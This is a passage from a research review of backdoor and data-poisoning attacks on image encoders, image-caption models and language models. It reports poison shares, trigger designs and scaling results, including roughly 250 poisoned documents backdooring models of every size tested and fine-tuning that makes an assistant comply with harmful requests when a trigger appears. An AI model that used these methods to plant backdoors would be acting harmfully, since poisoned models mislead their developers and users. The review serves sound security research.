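They also tested the mechanism by changing how training crops the pictures. When they forced the two crops to lie close together, so that both usually showed the object or both showed the patch, the attack's success rate on one task fell from 89.9% to 0.9%. Accuracy on clean images also fell, from 61.2% to 56.3%. Removing the other random alterations but keeping ordinary cropping left the success rate at 69.3%, which indicates that the attack depends mainly on cropping.

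A difference in the pictures may explain why putting the patch in only one view failed in Saha and colleagues' control but succeeded in CorruptEncoder. In the control, the view with the patch still showed the dog, so the encoder could match the views by the dog and ignore the patch. In CorruptEncoder's most useful pairs, the view with the patch doesn't contain the object.

*Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* (2024) also found that contrastive training only weakly associates fixed triggers with the target category. Its attacker designs the trigger by simulating the victim's training on a substitute model. Both papers suggest that the first attacks had low success rates because of their design, so those rates aren't evidence that encoders trained without labels are naturally resistant.

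### What the attacker has to know

All of these attacks require some pictures that the attacker knows belong to the target category. In *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) asked whether an attack could work without labels. Their attacker has a complete copy of an unlabelled dataset, marks some of the images, and redistributes the dataset, for example through an unofficial download site. The attacker chooses which images to mark by using an existing encoder to find a group that resemble one another and differ from the rest.

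On ImageNet-100, 99.7% of the images selected this way came from a single category. Marking them poisoned 0.6% of the data, and the attack then succeeded 74.5% of the time against an encoder trained with SimCLR, the contrastive method described earlier. An attacker who knew the labels succeeded 75.0% of the time. Marking the same number of randomly chosen images gave a success rate of 1.2%, about what would be expected by chance.

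With two cruder ways of selecting images, about 39% and 44% of the images came from a single category, far more than in a random selection, but the attack success rates were only 1.8% and 3.3%. At least on this dataset, most of the marked images seem to have to come from one category before the model associates the patch with it.

| Study | Images the attacker needs | Can the attacker choose the category? | Poison share | Success rate on ImageNet-100 |
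|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues | Several hundred from the target category | Yes | 0.5% | About 9% (MoCo v2) to 29% (BYOL) |
| Li and colleagues (CTRL) | A set from the target category | Yes | 1% | 20% to 39% |
| Zhang and colleagues (CorruptEncoder) | Three from the target category, plus unrelated backgrounds | Yes | 0.5% | 96% (MoCo v2) |
| Wang and colleagues | The whole dataset, without labels | No | 0.6% | 50% to 74% |

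The percentages in the last column aren't directly comparable. For instance, the CTRL study shrank the pictures to 64 by 64 pixels, and Wang and colleagues could identify the target only afterwards, as the category where most marked images ended up.

None of these attackers controls the training. In *DEFUSE* (2026), a study of defences, an attacker who poisons data knows only that the developer uses self-supervised learning. Of the attackers in the table, Saha's and Zhang's could reach a victim by posting pictures on the web, while Wang's has to persuade people to download a whole dataset from an unofficial source, which is closer to the third-party distribution described in the previous section.

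### When nobody adds a labelled classifier

In all the experiments so far, a classifier trained on labelled images turned the shifted embeddings into wrong answers. In October 2026, Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues removed that classifier in *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering*. Their models sort images into clusters during training, using one loss that matches views of an image and another that keeps the cluster assignments of those views consistent. The researchers use labels only afterwards, to check how well the clusters correspond to real categories.

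They poisoned between 5% and 20% of three datasets, each with 13,000 to 19,500 images. With 10% poisoned, accuracy on ImageNet-10, which has ten fairly distinct categories, was 88.4% on images without triggers and 73.3% on images with them. On STL-10, which also has ten categories, it fell from 76.5% to 10.4%, about the level of random assignment. Adding triggers to the images lowered a clean model's accuracy by at most half a percentage point on any of the three datasets.

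Poisoning sometimes lowered accuracy on images without triggers. On a set of 15 dog breeds, accuracy on these images was 36.6% for a clean model but 25.1% for a model trained with 10% poisoned data. A user who knew what accuracy to expect might have noticed the drop.

The attack also worked on three other clustering models, but its effect varied. On ImageNet-10, one model's score fell from 89.4% to 28.8%, while another's fell only from 90.7% to 70.9%.

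A backdoor can therefore disrupt a model's own grouping of images without any labelled classifier. This is a weaker result than getting a chosen label, because the researchers measured how badly the clusters broke down, not how often images landed where an attacker wanted them. They also poisoned at least ten times as large a share of the data as Saha and colleagues did in their main experiment. Although the threat model gives the attacker no labels, the researchers used the true categories to decide which images got which trigger, and in the main tests they gave every category its own. When they marked only one category of ImageNet-10, the triggers lowered accuracy from 89.3% to 80.5%. An attacker without labels would first have to find suitable groups of images, as Wang and colleagues' attacker did.

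### Small experiments and large encoders

The experiments from 2021 to 2024 used small models even for their time. Most of the encoders were versions of ResNet-18, which has about 11 million parameters, and ImageNet-100 has about 130,000 images. Meta's *Introducing DINOv3* reports that the original DINO, a research prototype, had 80 million parameters and was trained on a million images. According to *DINOv3* (2025), the largest model in that family has 6.7 billion parameters, and the main part of its training data contains 1.689 billion images, about 13,000 times as many as ImageNet-100.

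If success depends on the share of images that are poisoned, an attacker would need to poison half a percent of those 1,689 million images. That is more than eight million, which would be very hard to plant. The original 650 images would make up about 0.00004%.

In Saha and colleagues' experiments, about the same number of poisoned images had much less effect in a dataset ten times the size. They first marked every image in one category of ImageNet-100, about 1,300 images or 1% of the data. MoCo v2 then averaged 1,683 false positives, a success rate of about 34%. They also marked every Rottweiler image in the full ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. This was again about 1,300 images, but only 0.1% of the data, and it produced 1,013 false positives in a test set of 50,000 images, or about 2%.

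That result covers only one target category, so it isn't conclusive. Full ImageNet also has many more dog breeds, and the five categories that attracted the most marked images were all dog breeds, which suggests that the model linked the patch to dogs in general. Still, the result gives no reason to assume that a fixed number of images would be enough at any scale, as Souly and colleagues found for documents used to train language models. The attack on ImageNet-100 had almost no effect when only 0.05% of the images, about 65, carried the patch.

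DINOv3 still trains partly by comparing views of the same image, so the same mechanism could work on it. Wang and colleagues report that their attack also worked on the original DINO method, again on ImageNet-100. But DINOv3's developers started with about 17 billion public Instagram images, which had already been through the platform's content moderation, and used automatic clustering to select a balanced tenth of them. None of the poisoning experiments described here tested how such selection affects marked images.

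## How models trained on images and captions learn a trigger

The attackers in the previous section could change only the pictures, so most of them needed pictures of the category they wanted to imitate. An attacker who also writes the captions doesn't need such pictures, because the caption supplies the concept. For example, the attacker can add a small patch to a photograph of a beach and publish it with a caption about basketball. The attacker can choose any concept that people put into words, including one the developer never planned to classify.

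Training pulls the embeddings of the marked photograph and its false caption together, just as it does for a correct pair. If many marked photographs have captions about basketball, the patch may be all they have in common, and the model can lower its loss by associating the patch with basketball.

Carlini and Terzis estimated that an attacker would have to alter about a million images in CLIP's training data to reach the share of poisoned data that earlier attacks on supervised classifiers needed. They considered that unrealistic, so they assumed an attacker who could poison 100 to 10,000 times fewer images.

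### Which embedding moves

There is a complication that attackers on supervised classifiers don't face. Let $a = f(x \oplus bd)$ be the embedding of a marked image and $b = g(y)$ the embedding of its false caption. If we ignore the rescaling of embeddings to a standard length, their similarity is the inner product $\langle a, b \rangle$, and its gradients are

$$\frac{\partial \langle a, b \rangle}{\partial a} = b, \qquad \frac{\partial \langle a, b \rangle}{\partial b} = a$$

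Training can therefore move the image's embedding towards the caption's, the caption's towards the image's, or both. If the two embeddings start at right angles, their similarity is 0. Rotating either one 90 degrees towards the other raises the similarity to 1, as does rotating each by 45 degrees.

All three solutions fit the pair equally well, but only some help the attacker, who needs the image encoder to place any marked picture near the chosen concept. If training moves only the caption's embedding, the marked picture's embedding stays where an unmarked one's would be, and a classifier built on image embeddings will label the picture normally. In supervised training the label is fixed, so only the model's response to the image can change.

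To make the model move the embeddings of the marked images rather than those of the captions, Carlini and Terzis paired the images with many different captions about the same concept. The model could still move every caption's embedding, but they argued that moving those of the marked images is simpler. Clean data presumably help as well, since real photographs of basketball keep the embeddings of captions about it from moving much.

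They didn't test separately where the backdoor ended up. Xiang, Yang and Jiang (2026) tested this in *Beyond Native Success* by reproducing the attack and swapping encoders between a poisoned model and a clean one. Their test had ten categories, so chance alone would give a success rate of about 10%.

| Image encoder | Text encoder | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 9.9% |
| Poisoned | Clean | 99.99% |
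| Clean | Poisoned | 9.9% |
| Poisoned | Poisoned | 100% |

The poisoned image encoder was enough by itself, and the poisoned text encoder had no effect. Carlini and Terzis had hoped for this result, but Xiang and colleagues tested it from an easier starting point. They began with OpenAI's finished CLIP model, whose text encoder already had well-established embeddings, whereas Carlini and Terzis trained their models from scratch.

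In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*, Yang, He and colleagues (2022) found that another kind of poisoning can affect both encoders, though in different ways. They also started from a trained CLIP model, and added 125 false pairs, 0.08% of the data, that matched descriptions of sheep with one picture of an aeroplane. Afterwards, 92.8% of new searches for sheep returned that picture among the top five results, compared with 3.2% of searches with randomly chosen descriptions. This attack used no trigger, so it shows only that false pairs can also change how a model handles text.

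### Three hundred pairs among three million

Carlini and Terzis ran their main backdoor experiment on Conceptual Captions, a dataset of roughly three million image-caption pairs. The patch covered about 0.5% of each picture. When they poisoned 300 pairs (0.01% of the dataset), about half the attacks on zero-shot classification succeeded. None of the poisoned models was significantly less accurate on clean images.

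Training went through the data 30 times, so a model processed poisoned pairs about 9,000 times out of 90 million. With 1,024 pairs in a batch, roughly nine in ten batches contained no poisoned pair.

The researchers tested three poison shares and trained 32 models for each, which took nearly 10,000 GPU hours. They give the lowest share as 0.0005%, but their graph starts at 150 examples, which is 0.005% of three million, so the percentage in the text seems to have an extra zero.

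The paper also reports a targeted poisoning attack that used even fewer poisoned pairs. Three pairs among three million gave a 40% chance that a zero-shot classifier would put one chosen image into the attacker's category, out of 1,000 possible categories. All three pairs used the chosen image itself, so the model only had to memorise a false association for one picture, and the result is not an estimate of how many pairs a backdoor needs.

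Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, repeated the backdoor experiment while developing ways to find poisoned examples. Because of dead links, they could obtain only 2.3 million image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions. When they poisoned 0.01% of these, or about 230 pairs, the patch worked on 100% of test images. When they poisoned the same share of two other datasets, it worked on 100% of test images with Conceptual 12M, a larger dataset of the same kind, and on 96.9% with RedCaps.

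These rates are about twice what Carlini and Terzis reported, possibly because the set-ups differed. Huang and colleagues used a single target, "banana", which they chose partly because the word is common in the captions. They also used a different optimiser and a higher learning rate. Their false captions followed the standard wording of zero-shot tests, while Carlini and Terzis took theirs from the training data. The replication confirms that one poisoned pair in ten thousand can be enough, but it doesn't show that the attack would work reliably for every concept.

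Huang and colleagues also tried other triggers and a newer kind of image encoder, ViT-B/16, which is a transformer, the type of network also used in language models. Carlini and Terzis had used ResNet-50, an older design. The table gives success rates for models trained on Conceptual Captions.

| How the attacker marked the images | Poison share | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.01% (ResNet-50) or 0.1% (ViT-B/16) | 100% | 99.8% |
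| Patch, only on images whose captions already named the target | 0.07% | 95.0% | 19.0% |
| Photo filter | 0.1% | 78.7% | 41.4% |
| Slight distortion of the whole image | 0.1% | 83.8% | 12.2% |
| Faint second picture over the image | 0.1% | 75.9% | 95.8% |
| Faint repeating pattern | 0.1% | 67.3% | 82.9% |

The transformer seems to have needed a larger share of poisoned pairs than ResNet-50 for the patch trigger. After a rough search for the lowest share that worked, the researchers used 0.1% for the transformer and 0.01% for ResNet-50, but they report no result for the transformer at 0.01%. Neither encoder was consistently safer against the other triggers. An attack's success rate on one encoder is therefore a poor guide to its success rate on another, even when both learn from the same data.

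In the second row, the attacker writes no captions and adds the patch only to pictures that already show the target, much as Saha and colleagues did with Rottweilers. The datasets and tests are too different for an exact comparison, but with ResNet-50 the attack with captions worked much better than their image-only attack and poisoned a smaller share of the data. The caption probably explains the difference, because it links the patch directly to the name of the concept, while an image-only encoder has to form that link through the other contents of the picture.

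### Measuring a backdoor by similarity

Carlini and Terzis studied how the attack changes with the size of the dataset or model. Training 32 models for every setting would have taken too much compute, so they introduced the backdoor z-score, a measure that varies less from one model to the next, and used eight models per setting.

The idea is that a backdoored encoder gives similar embeddings to any two pictures with the patch, whatever else they show. The z-score compares this similarity with that of ordinary pairs of pictures. As printed, the definition is

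$$\frac{\operatorname{Mean}\left[\langle f(u \oplus bd), f(v \oplus bd) \rangle\right] - \operatorname{Mean}\left[\langle f(u), f(v) \rangle\right]}{\operatorname{Var}\left[\langle f(u), f(v) \rangle\right]}$$

where $u$ and $v$ are images drawn from a dataset, and the means and the variance cover many such pairs.

In a model with 0.01% of its training data poisoned, two marked images had an average similarity of 0.78, while two ordinary images typically had about 0.1. Carlini and Terzis describe this difference of 0.68 as five standard deviations, which implies a standard deviation of about $0.68 / 5 = 0.136$.

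The variance is the square of that, about 0.0185, and dividing by it as the printed formula requires would give a score of about 37. Every score in the paper's later experiments is below 6. The researchers evidently divided by the standard deviation, as z-scores normally do, and the "Var" in the definition looks like a misprint. The formula that fits their numbers is

$$z = \frac{\mu_{\text{marked}} - \mu_{\text{ordinary}}}{\sigma_{\text{ordinary}}} \approx \frac{0.78 - 0.1}{0.136} = 5$$

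Carlini and Terzis justify the z-score by showing that the probability that two ordinary images belong to the same category rises exponentially with their similarity. Their claim that the z-score "directly measures attack success rate" is too strong, because a high score means that marked pictures cluster together, but the cluster might not be near the attacker's concept. In their own results, a score of about five corresponded to a success rate of only about 50%.

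### Larger datasets and larger models

Carlini and Terzis used the z-score to test whether adding clean data weakens the attack. They kept the number of poisoned pairs fixed and trained on datasets of different sizes, up to the full three million pairs.

| Poisoned pairs | Training pairs | Poison share | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 50,000 | 0.6% | Strong |
| 300 | 3 million | 0.01% | Equally strong |
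| 75 | 1 million | 0.0075% | Strong |
| 75 | 2 million | 0.00375% | Weaker |
| 75 | 3 million | 0.0025% | Weaker |

With 300 poisoned pairs, the backdoor's strength stayed level while the poisoned share of the dataset fell by a factor of 60, so its strength is clearly not proportional to that share. Carlini and Terzis suggest that there is a threshold number of poisoned examples above which the dataset can grow without weakening the attack.

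The figures don't show whether that threshold is a fixed number of poisoned pairs or a fixed share of the dataset. The attack with 75 pairs still worked when they made up 0.0075% of the data, but was weaker at 0.00375%. The 300 pairs never made up less than 0.01%, and reaching 0.00375% would have required a dataset of eight million pairs, which the researchers didn't test. Every row of the table is consistent with the attack needing at least 0.005% of the data, or with it needing a few hundred examples once a dataset is large. The paper's conclusion that "scaling up the dataset" doesn't prevent the attack therefore goes further than its evidence on backdoors.

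Carlini and Terzis's results for targeted poisoning are no clearer. Three poisoned pairs in a dataset of three million succeeded 40% of the time. In a second dataset, a 15-million-pair subset of the photo collection YFCC, they poisoned the same share, 15 pairs, and succeeded 20% of the time. They take this to mean that the larger dataset wasn't much harder to poison.

In *ToxicTextCLIP*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) poisoned captions and enlarged the dataset while keeping the poisoned share fixed, so the number of poisoned pairs grew too. The attack's success rose quickly and then levelled off, which they consider consistent with the idea that success depends on the number of poisoned pairs. The result suggests that the share alone doesn't determine success, but a model trained on more pairs also learns more in general, and this design can't separate the two effects. The team also needed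 more poisoned pairs on YFCC than on Conceptual Captions to get similar results, which they attribute to YFCC's noisier data. Noise could also explain part of the difference that Carlini and Terzis found between the two datasets.

Huang and colleagues kept the share of poisoned pairs at 0.01% when they moved to larger datasets, so their results also don't show whether the number or the share matters. For a dataset as large as CLIP's, with 400 million pairs, an attacker would need a few hundred poisoned pairs if the number matters, and between 15,000 and 40,000 if the threshold is a share between 0.00375% and 0.01%. The LAION-400M experiment described earlier used a dataset that large, but it targeted single images and had no trigger. Souly and colleagues found a near-constant number for language models, but this is suggestive at best, since those models train on a different objective.

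Model size had a clearer effect. A model with one million parameters never learned the backdoor. With five million, the attack worked on some models (a z-score of 5.4) and failed on others (0.3). With 30 million, the z-score was always between 5.1 and 5.9. Larger models were also more accurate, and they seem to learn the planted association as part of learning more from the data.

Thirty million parameters is small by current standards, and later results don't clearly follow the trend. Huang and colleagues tested a transformer that is larger than ResNet-50 but seems to have needed more poisoned pairs. It was also slightly less accurate on clean images, at 15.2% against 17.0%, so it may have learned less from 2.3 million pairs. Their study is weak evidence against the earlier finding because it varied the encoder's design along with its size.

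### Zero-shot and trained classifiers

Carlini and Terzis tested their poisoned models with zero-shot classification and with a simple classifier trained on the models' embeddings of 50,000 labelled images. Targeted poisoning that worked on one classifier also worked on the other, but a backdoor could work on the zero-shot classifier and fail on the trained one. They had no explanation for this difference and left it for future work.

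One possible explanation is that training on false pairs moves marked images towards *captions* about basketball. A zero-shot classifier measures that distance because it compares images with written descriptions. A trained classifier doesn't use the text encoder and learns its boundaries from the embeddings of real basketball photographs, so a marked image could be close to the captions and still not be classified as basketball. This would fit the results, but none of these studies tested it.

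Xiang and colleagues found no such gap. Averaged over three runs, the patch succeeded 100% of the time with zero-shot classification and 99.98% with a trained classifier. This revises the earlier finding only for very strong backdoors, because two success rates near 100% can't differ much. Sorting images into ten categories is also much easier than sorting them into 1,000. Huang and colleagues also trained classifiers on their encoders' embeddings, but they reported only the accuracy on clean images.

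The success of the attack can still depend heavily on how the model is used. In an image-text retrieval test, Xiang and colleagues' poisoned model scored 0.0001 out of 1 for producing the attacker's target, although the same parameters had given nearly perfect attacks on both classifiers. A developer who tested only retrieval would have seen no sign of the backdoor, even with the right trigger.

### Triggers in the text

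An image-text model also reads text, so an attacker could put the trigger in a search query instead of a picture. Carlini and Terzis report attacking the text encoder successfully but give no figures. Yao and colleagues studied this case in detail, training models from scratch on one million pairs. With a single word as the trigger and 100 poisoned pairs (0.01% of the data), the top search result matched the attacker's chosen category in 92.7% of tests on data from Conceptual Captions and 70.6% on YFCC. With a clean model, it matched in 0.4% of tests. A simpler attack with randomly chosen captions reached 72.1% and 50.5%, so much of the effect didn't depend on their method of selecting and rewriting captions.

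Xiang and colleagues had much less success when they reproduced the attack. The target appeared among the top five results in 7.5% of their tests, and in 21.5% after they tried several stronger settings, compared with 98.9% for Yao and colleagues. Swapping in the poisoned text encoder also had no measurable effect. The most likely reason is the starting point. Xiang and colleagues again started with OpenAI's finished model, which had been trained on 400 million pairs, while Yao and colleagues trained their models from scratch on only the one million pairs in the poisoned dataset. The datasets and encoders also differed. For now, text triggers are well supported only in small models trained from scratch, whereas patches have worked in both settings.

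### Models that write about images

Many current systems go beyond matching images with text and write answers about an image. Developers often build them by connecting an image encoder to a language model and training the combination further. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks on such models, poisoned the data used in this further training. Some image triggers worked poorly on LLaVA-1.5 when 1% of the examples were poisoned, but at about 5%, all of them had consistently high success rates.

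Those shares are 100 to 500 times the 0.01% that was enough for a patch in CLIP-style pretraining. The datasets for this stage are usually much smaller, so the difference in the number of poisoned examples may be much smaller too. The model also has to produce specific text instead of moving an embedding. Carlini and Terzis found no significant loss of accuracy on clean inputs, but in the benchmark the quality of answers to such inputs varied noticeably from one trigger to another.

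## How many poisoned documents a language model needs

Carlini and Terzis's experiments did not establish whether a backdoor in an image-text model needs a fixed number of poisoned examples or a fixed share of the data. This question matters even more for language models because their training data are so large. According to Souly and colleagues, earlier work on pretraining had assumed an attacker who controls a fixed percentage of the data, in one case 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used.

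A larger model usually trains on more clean text, which might dilute the poison, but it also learns more from each example, so it might pick up a rare pattern sooner.

### Seventy-two poisoned models

The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio known as Chinchilla-optimal after an earlier study of how to divide a computing budget between model size and data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They tried each of these eight combinations of model size and data with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents and three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

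In each poisoned document, gibberish followed the trigger. To test a finished model, the researchers gave it the openings of 300 documents it had not trained on, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of the text it generated. Perplexity is high when tokens are hard to predict. If every token had a probability of 1 in 200, the perplexity would be 200. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which they could see the text degrade.

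With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. The perplexity figures are averages over many outputs, so they don't measure what share of triggered outputs turned into gibberish.

The 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents made up a smaller share of the data at each larger model size.

| Parameters | Training tokens at 20 per parameter | Share taken up by 250 documents |
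|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, including the runs with half and double the usual data. The poisoned share of the data therefore varied by a factor of 43, and the attack still worked.

### How constant is "near-constant"?

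The researchers did not test any number of poisoned documents between 100 and 250, so 250 is not a minimum. The gap also limits how precisely the final results can show that the requirement stays the same. If a small model needed 110 documents and a large one needed 240, the results would have been the same. A requirement that grew with roughly the fourth root of the amount of training data would fit those results too. Even then, a thousandfold increase in data would raise the number of documents needed less than sixfold, so the practical conclusion would hardly change.

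Results from during training give more detailed evidence. Because the researchers scattered the poisoned documents at random, models of every size had trained on about half of them by the midpoint of training. The backdoor appeared at similar stages in all the models, especially with 500 poisoned documents, where the ranges for different models overlapped throughout. This suggests that clean text did not dilute the poison much, since the larger models should otherwise have fallen behind.

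The reason the number stays level is less clear, because the main runs increased model size and data together. Larger models learn faster, which could offset the extra clean text. The runs with half and double the data separate the effect of data from that of model size, but only over a fourfold range and for the two smaller sizes. Souly and colleagues accept that larger models may be easier to poison if clean data have even a small diluting effect. Hu and colleagues later trained models of three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens with the same share of poison, and the attack worked better on the larger ones.

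If the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant only when model size and training data grow together, a small model trained on an unusually large amount of text might need more than 250. The highest ratio in the gibberish experiments was 40 training tokens per parameter, but Hu and colleagues used about 167 for their smallest model.

### Spreading the poison across batches

Training from scratch is expensive, so the researchers studied other factors by resuming the training of Pythia, a family of openly available models whose developers released copies saved throughout training. They started from the halfway point of the 6.9-billion-parameter version. The backdoor was now meant to switch the model's output from English to German. This might have been harder to learn than producing gibberish, a general collapse of the output, because it requires a specific change that keeps the text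 coherent.

A model updates its parameters once after each batch of training examples. Pythia's batches contain 1,024 examples. The researchers varied how often a batch contained poisoned examples and how many it contained, so that the overall poisoned share ranged from 0.1% to 5%. Models trained on the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates, regardless of that share.

Individual poisoned examples were less effective when each batch contained more of them. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, and that a batch produces only one update however many poisoned examples it contains. If learning took five such updates, for example, it would require about 510 poisoned examples when they make up 10% of each batch, but 2,560 when they make up 50%. The researchers left testing this explanation to future work.

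The effect should matter little for an outsider whose documents end up scattered through the training data. If 250 documents were spread at random across the 143,000 batches of Pythia's full training run, the chance that any two shared a batch would be only about one in five.

In another test, the researchers trained Pythia on batches of only poisoned examples, starting from points about a quarter, half and nearly all of the way through its original training. The attack became strong after about four batches in each case, even though the last model had seen four times as much clean text as the first. But four batches contain about 4,100 poisoned examples, more than sixteen times the 250 in the gibberish experiment. The number of poisoned examples needed was nearly constant within each experiment but varied widely between experiments.

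### Poisoning a model during fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also poisoned models that were already assistants by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples. They wanted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. They trained it on between 1,000 and 100,000 examples, with five runs for each setting. The success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and the total number of examples had little effect. The same was true of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through the company's public service.

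In these tests, the extra clean data were harmless instructions. For every harmful request with the trigger, the training set always contained exactly one harmful request without it, which the model learned to refuse. The experiment therefore shows that adding unrelated examples doesn't protect a model, but it didn't test the effect of adding many more refusals.

For the language-switching version on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest set and 0.09% of the largest.

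The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, had a much larger effect than the amount of data. On a training set of 1,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 as the researchers lowered the learning rate by a factor of 16. An attacker doesn't control this setting and usually doesn't know it, so even with a reliable rule about numbers, the attacker couldn't be sure how many poisoned examples to inject.

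Poisoned examples worked best when they were spread evenly through fine-tuning. When they all came first, later clean training mostly removed the backdoor. When they all came last, 100 or more worked well but 20 did not, and the attack mostly failed if the learning rate had already fallen close to zero.

### The fitted curves

To describe these results with a formula, the researchers used symbolic regression, a computer search through many possible equations for a simple one that fits the data. For language switching on GPT-3.5 Turbo, with $k$ poisoned examples among $n$ in total, the search produced

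$$\text{attack success rate} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{k}}$$

The exponent $0.9^k$ shrinks towards zero as $k$ grows, which pushes the success rate towards 1. Solving for the number of poisoned examples needed to reach a success rate $s$ gives

$$k = \frac{\log\left(\dfrac{\log (n/2)}{\log (1/s)}\right)}{\log(1/0.9)}$$

The size of the training set, $n$, appears inside two logarithms, so $k$ grows roughly as $\log\log n$. With natural logarithms, a hundredfold increase in data, from 1,000 examples to 100,000, raises $\log\log n$ by only about a quarter, from 1.93 to 2.44.

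| Training examples | $\log\log n$ | Poisoned examples for 80% success, from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.93 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 2.22 | 35 |
| 100,000 | 2.44 | 37 |

The number of poisoned examples the formula predicts rises by only five over the whole range, but the predictions are too low, since the experiments needed 50 to 90. Rounding may explain the gap, because a constant of 0.94 instead of 0.9 would give about 54 at the start of the range and 63 at the end. The formula is therefore better at predicting how slowly the required number grows than the number itself.

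The fit for Llama has a similar form, while the one for Pythia doesn't contain $n$ at all:

$$\text{attack success rate} = 0.0047^{\,0.37^{k}}$$

Here $k$ evidently counts fully poisoned batches, although the paper describes it as the number of poisoned samples. At $k = 4$ the formula gives 90%, which matches the four batches in the experiment. If $k$ counted single examples, four would be enough to install the backdoor, which nothing in the study suggests.

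The researchers warn that many other equations would fit equally well, and that small changes to the data or the permitted mathematical operations can make the search produce a different one. The three fine-tuning sets are also far smaller than a pretraining corpus, so we can't tell from the curves whether $\log\log n$ growth would continue to billions of documents.

### Two theories from 2026

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, offer a mathematical explanation based on a very simple classifier. Clean inputs form two clouds of points, one for each class, with normally distributed noise. The attacker takes a fraction $\pi$ of one class, shifts those points by a distance $\alpha$ in a fixed direction, which acts as the trigger, and gives them the other class's label. The classifier is a single artificial neuron:

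$$f(x) = w^\top x + \frac{\beta}{2}(u^\top x)^2 + c$$

The sign of $f(x)$ is the predicted class. The first term is an ordinary linear classifier. The second depends on how far an input lies along a direction $u$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly. Training sets $w$, $\beta$ and $c$ to the values that best fit unlimited data.

They compare a purely linear classifier, where $\beta$ is zero, with one where $u$ points along the trigger, after an adjustment for the noise. The second case represents feature learning, in which a network adapts its internal representations to patterns in its training data.

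In the linear case, the poison tilts $w$ by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha$. A test input with the trigger has moved a distance $\alpha$ in the same direction, so the total push towards the wrong label is proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$. With feature learning, $\beta$ grows as $\pi\alpha^2$ and the squared term grows as $\alpha^2$, so the push is proportional to $\pi\alpha^4$. To keep the attack equally successful as the poison share falls, the attacker needs a trigger of strength

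$$\alpha_{\text{linear}} \propto \pi^{-1/2} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \alpha_{\text{feature}} \propto \pi^{-1/4}$$

Cutting the poison share by a factor of 100 requires a trigger ten times as strong in the linear case, but only about 3.2 times as strong with feature learning. For a small poison share and a strong trigger unrelated to the difference between the classes, the success rate with feature learning approaches

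$$\Phi\left(-S + \frac{1+2S^2}{S}\cdot\frac{\varrho}{4+\varrho}\right), \qquad \varrho = \pi\alpha^4T^4$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $S$ measures how far apart the classes are relative to the noise, and $T$ converts the trigger's strength into the same units. If $S$ is 1.5, clean accuracy is about 93%. The attack succeeds 7% of the time when $\varrho$ is zero and 63% when it is 4, and it can't rise above 98.5% however large $\varrho$ becomes.

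Seddik and Seddik's formula implies that an attacker using a fixed trigger must poison a fixed *share* of the data, because $\varrho$ then stays the same only if $\pi$ does. The formula therefore doesn't predict a constant number of poisoned documents, although they present this as the theoretical counterpart of the finding that 250 documents are enough at any scale. To keep the number of poisoned examples fixed while the data grow, the attacker has to strengthen the trigger. Going from 12 billion to 260 billion tokens would require a trigger about 2.2 times as strong, whereas Souly and colleagues used the same trigger throughout. The theory assumes unlimited data, so the number of poisoned examples doesn't appear in it.

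The two might still be reconcilable. Strength has no obvious meaning for a string of text, and a larger language model might represent the same string more distinctly, which would act like a stronger trigger. The theory has no term for model size, so it can't be used to check this. Its tests also used much larger shares of poison, from 1% to 36%, and most used artificial points drawn with the same averages and spread as small image datasets. Still, the theory gives a good reason to expect networks that learn features to be easier to poison than a linear analysis suggests.

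Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, address a different question, which is how much poison harms a model's performance on ordinary text. They don't model triggers. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training tokens is corrupted, they measure the relative rise in perplexity on clean text:

$$\Delta(\varepsilon) = \frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}(\varepsilon)}{P_{\text{clean}}} - 1 \approx C\varepsilon^a$$

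If perplexity rose from 20 to 21, for example, $\Delta$ would be 0.05. In the experiments, the exponent $a$ was not a whole number and changed with model size and during training.

A fractional exponent is surprising. When a model fits clean data as well as possible, a small change in its parameters barely affects the loss. The researchers prove that if the loss also varies smoothly with $\varepsilon$, the harm must be proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. Something in language-model training must therefore break these assumptions.

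Their suggestion is that much of the useful information sits in rare, extreme examples. They build a regression model in which the probability of an example larger than $t$ is $t^{-q}$, and a cutoff limits the influence of any single example. A high cutoff preserves more of the information in rare clean examples, but it also gives the poison more influence. Choosing the best cutoff for each level of poison produces a fractional exponent, which takes one of two values:

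$$a = \frac{q}{q+2} \qquad \text{or} \qquad a = 2 - \frac{2}{q}$$

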